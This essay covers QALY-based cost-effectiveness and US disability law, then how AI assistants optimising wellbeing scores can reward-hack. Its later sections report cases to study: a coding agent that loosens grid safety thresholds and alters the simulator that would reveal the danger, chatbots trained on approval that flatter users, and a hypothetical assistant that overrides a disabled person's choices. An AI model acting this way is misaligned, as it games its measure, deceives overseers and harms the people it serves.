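Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?*, looked for evidence of discrimination in published cost-effectiveness analyses (CEAs). They first worked through five theoretical scenarios in which a treatment changed quality or length of life by different amounts for disabled and nondisabled patients. Then they searched a registry for analyses of chronic diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, that reported results for both groups. In 9 of the 11 analyses, the disabled group did better, with a larger gain in QALYs, a lower cost per QALY, or a treatment that was cheaper and more effective.

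ISPOR's *New Study Sheds Light on QALY and Disability Debate* (2026) presents this as no evidence that QALYs inherently disadvantage disabled people. The study's own conclusion is more cautious and covers only the scenarios and analyses the researchers examined. Eleven analyses is a small number, and the results may depend heavily on the diseases studied. Patients disabled by arthritis have a lot to gain from an arthritis drug, so it isn't surprising that they often gain more QALYs. The same may not be true of a patient with a permanent spinal injury who needs a cancer drug to stay alive.

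Ma and colleagues attribute the differences in their scenarios to changes in utility and length of life, not to a systematic bias. Critics of the QALY could accept this and still object that the same ten years count for less when a disabled person lives them. They don't claim that disabled people always gain fewer QALYs. The study is good evidence against the broad claim that QALYs usually disadvantage disabled patients, but not against the narrower objection.

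### Equal value for added years

ICER's own solution is to publish a second measure alongside the QALY, the equal value of life years gained (evLYG). It counts every added year at 0.851, the average health of the US population, whatever the patient's own health. The ten years in the earlier example are therefore worth 8.51 whoever lives them. Improvements during the years that the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in a QALY:

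$$\text{evLYG} = 0.851 \times \text{years added} + \text{quality gained in the years already expected}$$

Another measure, health years in total (HYT), counts each added year as 1 and adds any change in quality over the patient's whole remaining life, including the added years. The table applies all three measures to someone who would otherwise live five years at a quality of 0.6.

| What the drug does | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
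|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years at 0.6 | 6 | 8.51 | 10 |
| Adds ten years and raises quality to 0.8 throughout | 9 | 9.51 | 13 |
| Adds ten years, with side effects that lower quality to 0.3 in those years | 3 | 8.51 | 7 |
| Adds no years but raises quality to 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The evLYG treats the first and third drugs as equally good, even though the extra years are much worse with the third. It can therefore rank a treatment above one that every patient prefers. Suppose one drug adds eight years at a utility of 0.6 and another adds nine years at 0.3. The second scores higher on the evLYG, by 7.66 to 6.81, even if all the patients would rather have the first. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, cite a proof that any ranking that values added years equally can conflict with unanimous preferences in this way.

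The evLYG is also limited because it equals the QALY when a treatment doesn't extend life, as the bottom row shows. It therefore doesn't address the complaint that the wrong people set the weights.

Lakdawalla and Doctor also show that both alternatives can give inconsistent results as medicine improves. Suppose doctors first adopt the drug in the top row, which adds ten years, and later replace it with the drug in the second row, which improves all 15 years. By the evLYG, the first step gains 8.51 and the second gains 15 × 0.2 = 3, or 11.51 in total. Going straight to the better drug gains only 9.51, although the patient ends up in the same position. HYT gives 13 either way in this case, but it goes wrong if the improvement in quality comes first. That step gains 1 and the added years then gain 10, which makes 11 instead of 13. QALYs add up to 9 by every route. (Lakdawalla and Doctor's version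 of the evLYG counts an added year as 1 instead of 0.851, but the inconsistency is the same.)

They prefer a method called generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), which compares patients with their own health before they became ill. In a simplified version, a year at quality $Q$ counts as

$$\frac{Q}{Q_0}$$

where $Q_0$ is the person's quality of life before the illness. A woman with a permanent disability at 0.6 gets cancer, and treatment returns her to 0.6 for ten years. Each year counts as 0.6/0.6 = 1, so she gains 10, as much as a patient who returns to full health. But a man who was in full health until a stroke left him at 0.6 would gain only 6 from ten more years in the same state. Someone has to decide whether a disability is part of the patient's normal health or part of the illness, which is especially hard for a condition like muscular dystrophy that is both. Lakdawalla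 and Doctor acknowledge that GRACE doesn't prevent discrimination in every case.

An agency could also keep the QALY unchanged and report separately how a decision would affect disadvantaged groups. Browne and colleagues favour methods that show a committee how much total health it would give up for fairness, or the reverse. The committee still has to decide how to balance the two, but no judgement about fairness is hidden inside the measure of health.

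### What American law forbids

In the early 1990s, Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more residents by covering fewer treatments. The state ranked treatments partly on the basis of a telephone survey about how bad people thought various symptoms and limitations would be. HHS rejected the plan in August 1992 because it thought the ranking undervalued life with a disability and would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. It approved a revised plan the following year, after Oregon removed the survey's quality-of-life values. Tony Coelho, who sponsored the Act in Congress and later chaired PIPC, describes the decision more broadly in an account published by PIPC, saying that HHS told states they couldn't use QALYs to decide what Medicaid covers.

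The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set two limits, which the asthma charity AAFA (2023) quotes in a letter to HHS. A federally funded research institute may not use a cost per QALY as a threshold to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. HHS may not use one as a threshold for coverage, payment or incentives in Medicare, the programme for older and some disabled people. Both limits also cover similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability. They don't prevent anyone from calculating a QALY, and they don't apply to Medicaid or private insurers.

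In a 2019 report, the National Council on Disability found that QALYs could lead to discrimination and called for a ban on their use across all federal programmes, including Medicaid. Congress took a narrower approach in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices. Under the Act, according to Lakdawalla and Doctor, Medicare can't use evidence in a way that gives less value to extending the life of someone who is elderly, disabled or terminally ill. This restriction addresses the life-extension problem but still allows measures of quality of life.

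HHS took a similar approach in 2024 when it updated its rules under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. One section, *Value assessment methods* (2024), forbids these organisations to deny people services or give them unequal access by using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". For example, an insurer covered by the rule couldn't restrict access to a drug because the insurer's method gives less value to extending the lives of people with cystic fibrosis. HHS explains that the rule bans discriminatory uses of a method, not the method itself. A state could apparently still use QALYs to compare two arthritis drugs that don't affect survival, subject to the general ban on discrimination.

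The evLYG seems to fit the wording of this rule, but its legal status is still disputed. The consumer group Families USA (2024) asked HHS to confirm that organisations could use it to set fair drug prices. DREDF's *ICER Analyses Based on the QALY Violate Disability Nondiscrimination Law* (2021) argues that using a QALY is illegal even with an evLYG next to it. The evLYG doesn't protect anyone if a committee sees both numbers and follows the QALY.

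Some members of Congress want a complete ban. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to ban QALYs and "similar measures" from coverage and payment decisions in federal health programmes. The vote followed party lines, and according to Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House*, a leading Democrat called the bill a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine the government's efforts to cut drug prices. The bill didn't become law. Its successor, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, would cover Medicaid and federal employees' insurance as well as Medicare. Its sponsors introduced it on 10 June 2025, and the bill tracker Congress Docket (2025) lists no action after its referral to committees that day. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

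The 2024 rule was nearly eliminated in 2026. Texas, Alaska and Florida had asked a federal court to strike down all of it, mainly because of provisions that required states to serve disabled people in the "most integrated setting" appropriate to their needs, which often means at home with support instead of in an institution. In June 2026 lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that the underlying laws don't require states to do this. The government then stopped defending the provisions and agreed to a settlement, set out in the *Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

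The court approved the settlement on 23 September 2026. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) lists the provisions the settlement removed, and the ban on discounting life extension isn't among them. The states' remaining claims ended without a ruling, so the states could sue again. LeadingAge, which represents non-profit providers of services for older people, points out that a 1999 Supreme Court decision against unjustified institutionalisation still stands. But the federal rules now protect disabled people more clearly from having their added years of life discounted than from having to spend those years in an institution.

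### Doing things yourself or deciding for yourself

Where disabled people live matters partly because it affects who controls their daily routine. In an institution, staff may decide when residents get up, what they eat and who helps them wash. The independent living movement, which disabled students and activists built in California in the 1960s and 1970s, campaigned for people to get support in their own homes and to direct it themselves. The movement defined independence as making one's own decisions, even if someone else carried them out.

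The researcher Gerben DeJong wrote in 1979 that someone who gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant's help and then goes to work is more independent than someone who spends two hours dressing alone and then stays at home.

The EQ-5D would rank them in the opposite order on self-care, and ICECAP-A might do the same on autonomy, depending on how the person with the assistant understands "independent". On ASCOT, though, that person could truthfully report having as much control over daily life as they want.

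HHS makes a related point about medical treatment in its 2024 rule. Under the rule, hospitals generally can't refuse to treat disabled people because they will need a ventilator, a personal assistant or other continuing support. The department notes that people who rely on such support often report a good quality of life, and it argues that doctors who refuse them treatment override their autonomy. On this view, people who depend on a machine to breathe still have autonomy, and a doctor takes it away by deciding that their lives aren't worth living.

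Being able to do things without help still matters to many people. Someone may prefer to dress alone because it is private, or because assistants arrive late. A good questionnaire would have separate questions about what people can do without help and what they decide for themselves.

### When AI systems share out help

An AI system that uses a wellbeing score to allocate help would repeat the life-extension problem. Suppose a company monitors emergency alarms in people's homes and has one response team available when two alarms go off. The first caller has a 50% chance of surviving with help, and would then live ten years in full health. The second has an 80% chance and would live ten years with a disability at 0.6. Neither will survive without help. The expected gains are

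$$0.5 \times 10 \times 1 = 5 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 4.8$$

so the system sends the team to the caller it is less likely to save. Counting every added year at 0.851 would reverse the decision, with 6.8 for the disabled caller and 4.3 for the other.

That repair would still disadvantage people with fewer years left. If the second caller were the 82-year-old woman, with five years to live, her expected gain would be 0.8 × 5 × 0.851 = 3.4, and the team would go to the first caller. HHS's guidance on rationing care in emergencies warns against this kind of calculation, because long-term survival is hard to predict and disabled people tend to lose out when hospitals use it. A system that followed the guidance would compare the callers' chances of surviving the emergency and send the team to the woman. It could still use wellbeing scores for other decisions, such as which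 features to develop.

The scores also have to be accurate for disabled people. HHS gives the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which doctors use to judge how severe a brain injury is. It gives a worse score to patients who can't speak clearly or move when asked. A patient with cerebral palsy may be unable to do either on an ordinary day, so a hospital that uses the scale to predict survival could wrongly conclude that the patient is likely to die. An AI system that judges distress or mental capacity from someone's speech could make a similar mistake, so it would need to know what is normal for that person.

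A mistaken autonomy score can do harm in a less obvious way. Suppose a man with a spinal injury does two of ten daily tasks without help but makes nine of the ten main decisions about his day. If an AI assistant took over all the decisions, his wellbeing would rise by 0.10 and his autonomy would fall to zero. The assistant's designer treats one point of autonomy as worth 0.4 points of wellbeing.

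| What the autonomy score measures | Score now | Cost of taking over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks he does unaided | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | Take over |
| Decisions he makes | 0.9 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | Leave him in charge |

If the designer scores autonomy by how many tasks a person does without help, the man seems to have little autonomy to lose. The people who rely most on others for physical help would then get the least protection against an assistant that makes their decisions for them. The assistant could also withdraw help that the man wants, because his score would rise if he did up his own buttons, even with difficulty.

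Counting decisions is better, but the designer must include decisions people make with help. A woman with a learning disability may choose where to live after visiting several flats with her sister and talking over the costs. If the system counts only the decisions she makes alone, it treats her sister's help as a loss of autonomy, even though she might have had no real choice without it.

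## What changes when a machine optimises the measure?

A health agency uses its measure to compare a few treatments that other people devised, and a committee can overrule the result. An AI system can use a measure to search through many options. Suppose the 82-year-old woman's assistant can switch twenty features of her day on or off, such as a locked cooker or a morning call from a neighbour. That gives 2²⁰ arrangements, or just over a million. The assistant could score them all and adopt the one with the highest score before she wakes up.

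*Foundations of Computational Agents* warns about optimising qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. Designers have to infer these qualities from observable measures such as student ratings, and a system that maximises the ratings may not produce better teaching. Wellbeing can't be observed directly either.

### The winner's score is partly luck

Let an arrangement's measured value be its true value plus an error. Suppose the two are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The arrangement with the highest score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a lucky error. Since both have the same spread, each makes up half of the winning score on average:

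$$\text{average true value} = \text{average error} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five draws and 4.86 for a million.

| Options | Winner's measured value | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The larger search is still worthwhile, because the true value rises along with the error. But the error can lead the assistant to a harmful choice when it weighs the gain against a loss. Suppose one standard deviation is worth 0.03 on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 1, and the winning arrangement also takes away control over daily life that is worth 0.15 to her. The best of a million has a measured gain of 0.21, so the assistant goes ahead. The true gain is only 0.10, so she ends up worse off by 0.05. The best of five would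 have had a measured gain of 0.05, which is less than the loss, so the assistant would not have gone ahead.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every option, the ranking is still correct. Errors do damage when they are largest for the options that the search favours.

### Errors that leave no real gain

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed one their probability falls much more slowly with size. Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, so that doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times less likely, and the standard deviation is still 1. Among five options, an error of more than five standard deviations turns up about one time in 40. Among a million, the largest error is typically over 100, while the best true value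 is only about 5. The winner is therefore nearly always the option with the largest error, and its true value is on average just 0.03 above that of an option chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a measure's errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the options that pass a very high cut-off on the measure are on average no better than the rest. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the true value of those options keeps rising with the cut-off. The scores from two chatbot reward models they examined mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of true value and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

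An EQ-5D score can't exceed 1, so it can't contain an error of 100 standard deviations. But a search through a million arrangements may find thousands that score 1 and could differ greatly in ways the questionnaire doesn't cover.

### What the questionnaire leaves out

Suppose the assistant may put cameras in up to ten places in the woman's home. The first, over the stairs, adds 0.02 to her measured wellbeing by catching falls early, and each further camera adds half as much as the one before. The first two provide three-quarters of the total benefit. The tenth adds only 0.00004, but the assistant still installs it if the score leaves out privacy. Subtracting even 0.001 per camera for lost privacy would make it stop at five.

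The assistant can trade away her right to refuse in the same way. If refusing sometimes makes her less safe, and being able to refuse adds nothing to her score, the assistant can raise that score by making refusal tedious. A separate limit on overriding her wouldn't prevent this, because she could technically still say no.

Health measures omit privacy, but this rarely matters when an agency compares migraine drugs, because nobody designed the drugs to exploit gaps in a questionnaire. A committee could also object if a treatment required intrusive monitoring of patients at home.

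Designers can add privacy to the score once they notice the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this kind of repair works for any one failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, a coding agent has to reduce power cuts on an electricity grid. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

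They also prove a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{b} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}\right]$$

Here $v$ is the true value the designer requires, $b$ is roughly what the system would achieve by maximising a random objective, and $p$ is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. If we invent values of $v$ = 0.5, $b$ = 0.01 and $p$ = one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two lives provides at most one bit, and the British survey by Bansback and colleagues collected about 27,000 choices.

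This calculation is too pessimistic for a value set. The theorem assumes that the designer can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's, whereas a value set uses 20 weights to predict the values of thousands of states. Marklund and colleagues argue that such generalisation wouldn't help much, but their argument also relies on strong simplifying assumptions.

### Lives that no respondent valued

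Generalising has its own risk, because the current UK value set relies on a statistical model's predictions for most EQ-5D profiles. An agency can tolerate some bad predictions because it mostly uses the value set for states that patients are in, and a badly predicted profile that hardly anyone has makes little difference to an average. But an AI system that searches the whole value set is especially likely to choose a profile whose predicted value is too high.

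Suppose a survey finds that losing control over daily life lowers a person's score by 0.12, having no visitors lowers it by 0.12, and feeling unsafe lowers it by 0.30. No respondent considered someone with neither control nor visitors. The woman now has control and visitors but feels unsafe, so she scores 0.70. The assistant finds an arrangement that makes her feel completely safe by managing her whole day and keeping visitors out. The model adds up the two losses and predicts a score of 0.76. If having neither control nor company lowers the score by an extra 0.20, the true value is 0.56. The arrangement then makes her life worse by 0.14 instead of improving it by the predicted 0.06.

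The surveys behind ICECAP-A and the EQ-HWB left out interactions of this kind. Some arrangements also aren't described in any questionnaire. A respondent who valued "seeing friends weekly" presumably wasn't picturing an assistant that imitates those friends.

### Training on approval

Developers have already trained AI systems on measures of how users feel. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people give to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained on hearts directly, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate. They then trained two new versions partly on the predicted hearts and tested them on real users:

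| Weight on hearts in training | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The version that gave the reward model more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model worked well for evaluating chatbots trained on other objectives, but optimising it made the chatbot less helpful.

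*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. Users often left clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so models trained to predict their ratings scored long answers above questions. Training on such ratings would make the woman's assistant less likely to ask her before it acts. The developers decided not to optimise directly for these models' scores and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

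Another approach replaces real users with simulated ones. *RLVER* (2025) introduced a method in which a language model plays a user and reports an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The final score becomes the reward. About a quarter of these simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the share of approval-seeking users from 0 to 50% while training a small language model. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of these people to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of those judged at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without approval-seeking users barely changed this figure, and each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

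The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it had become more likely to approve of both. Asking for honesty hardly helped. Among people at fault, approval rose by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and by 13 points for those who didn't. Someone who wants candid advice could therefore get flattery because other users like it. The main experiment used one small model and simulated users, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial assistants. But Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in five of six usable models that other developers had trained for empathy and released.

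Results elsewhere are more mixed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In one experiment, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other. Most of the other harms measured increased. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that empathy itself is the cause.

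The problem also affects measures that aren't emotional. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions as its training reward rose. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

### Allowing for uncertainty

One remedy is to discount scores that are likely to be wrong. In the example with normal distributions, half of any measured gain is error on average, so a designer should halve it. Discounting changes the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. An arrangement with a measured gain of 3 and a reliability of 0.5 has an expected true gain of 1.5. One with a measured gain of 2 and a reliability of 0.9 has an expected true gain of 1.8, so the assistant should prefer it.

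If designers are unsure how much control over daily life matters, it helps for the machine to act only when an arrangement is good across a range of plausible weights. This doesn't protect privacy if the measure leaves privacy out, because every set of weights then values it at zero.

Penalising unfamiliar options may help with omissions too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model write up to 512 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. They trained a second program to recognise typical answers and used it to lower the scores of unusual ones.

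| Test | Peak accuracy, score alone | Accuracy with 512 answers, score alone | Accuracy with 512 answers, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| Harder maths | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on school maths, the only subject the second program was trained on, but less of it on the other tests. On those tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better than the penalty, with accuracies of 11.9% and 22.1%.

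A penalty of this kind would steer the woman's assistant towards arrangements close to how people already live. Most of these respect privacy to some degree, so the penalty would protect privacy even if the designers forgot to list it. But the assistant might also reject an unusual arrangement that would suit her very well. And if its examples of normal life came from institutions where staff make most of the decisions, it would treat the loss of control as normal.

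### Searching less

A second remedy is for the assistant to pick at random from the top 1% of arrangements instead of choosing the one with the highest score. With normal errors, this reduces the average true gain by nearly half, from about 3.4 standard deviations to 1.9. With the heavy-tailed errors, it raises the average from about 0.03 to 0.6.

Leo Gao and colleagues showed in the early 2020s that optimising a reward model often improves true quality at first and then reduces it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to find the turning point for methods that generate several answers and select one. The technique needs some data on true quality, which a designer of a wellbeing objective lacks. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some limited amount of optimisation is better than none, but their proof doesn't give the amount.

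Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of preference data. If $M$ comparisons are relevant to a decision and the spread of true values is $\sigma$, the achievable gain is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln M\}}$$

where $K$ measures how hard the system optimises. For choosing the best of $N$ options, $K$ is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.8 for five options and 12.8 for a million. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, further searching brings no benefit and may do harm.

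Bansback and colleagues' 27,000 choices give a $\ln M$ of 10.2, which corresponds to a search of about 73,000 options. The gain proved achievable by Aouad and colleagues levels off much sooner, at about 450 options. A search of a million options is too large by either figure. The theory treats options as unrelated, so these numbers are only a rough guide for a value set. The relationship fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a large reward model made those comparisons in place of people.

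The simplest way to optimise less is to give the doubtful measure a small weight. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the lower weight on hearts produced about a third of the increase in reactions and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness seen with the higher weight, without the repetitive goodbyes. Another way is to choose at random among several high-scoring options, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with models that control robots and found only a modest benefit. No single setting worked best for both safety and completing the task.

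### Asking people again

A person could review the assistant's choices, as a NICE committee reviews a cost per QALY, but could only choose from the shortlist the assistant presents. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the shortlist contains the five highest-scoring arrangements out of a million, even a perfect reviewer will do hardly any better than with five drawn at random.

Reviewers may also like the same things that raised the score. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, written by the same model before and after training. People chose the trained model's version 56% of the time, although training had slightly increased the model's rate of misrepresentation. Asking specific questions works better than asking for general approval. Standard tests of flattery and empathy missed the change that Zhang and colleagues found, but human annotators agreed closely on whether a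 reply had told someone at fault that they weren't in the wrong. A reviewer of the woman's assistant should therefore ask whether she could have refused, as well as whether she seems satisfied. Someone still has to think of the question, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that reading replies by hand doesn't scale to a large service.

Designers could also keep collecting new preferences as the assistant finds new arrangements. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of, but leave open whether this would prevent a catastrophe.

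The timing of the questions matters too. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer an optional mode trained and evaluated on long-term wellbeing, using outcomes such as regret and progress towards people's goals instead of approval after each reply. This would catch some harms that a heart reaction misses, but the feedback would arrive slowly. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, point out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly. If the woman's assistant makes 50 decisions a day and she answers a wellbeing questionnaire every 90 days, each set of answers covers 4,500 decisions, and a low score won't show which of them to change.

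Health researchers choose the states for a valuation survey before they know how anyone will use the results. For an AI system, they could choose some of the states later, by letting the assistant search without acting and then asking people to value the arrangements it ranks highest. In the example of the woman without visitors, respondents would see the combination that the first survey missed, and their answers could correct the prediction of 0.76 before the assistant acted on it.
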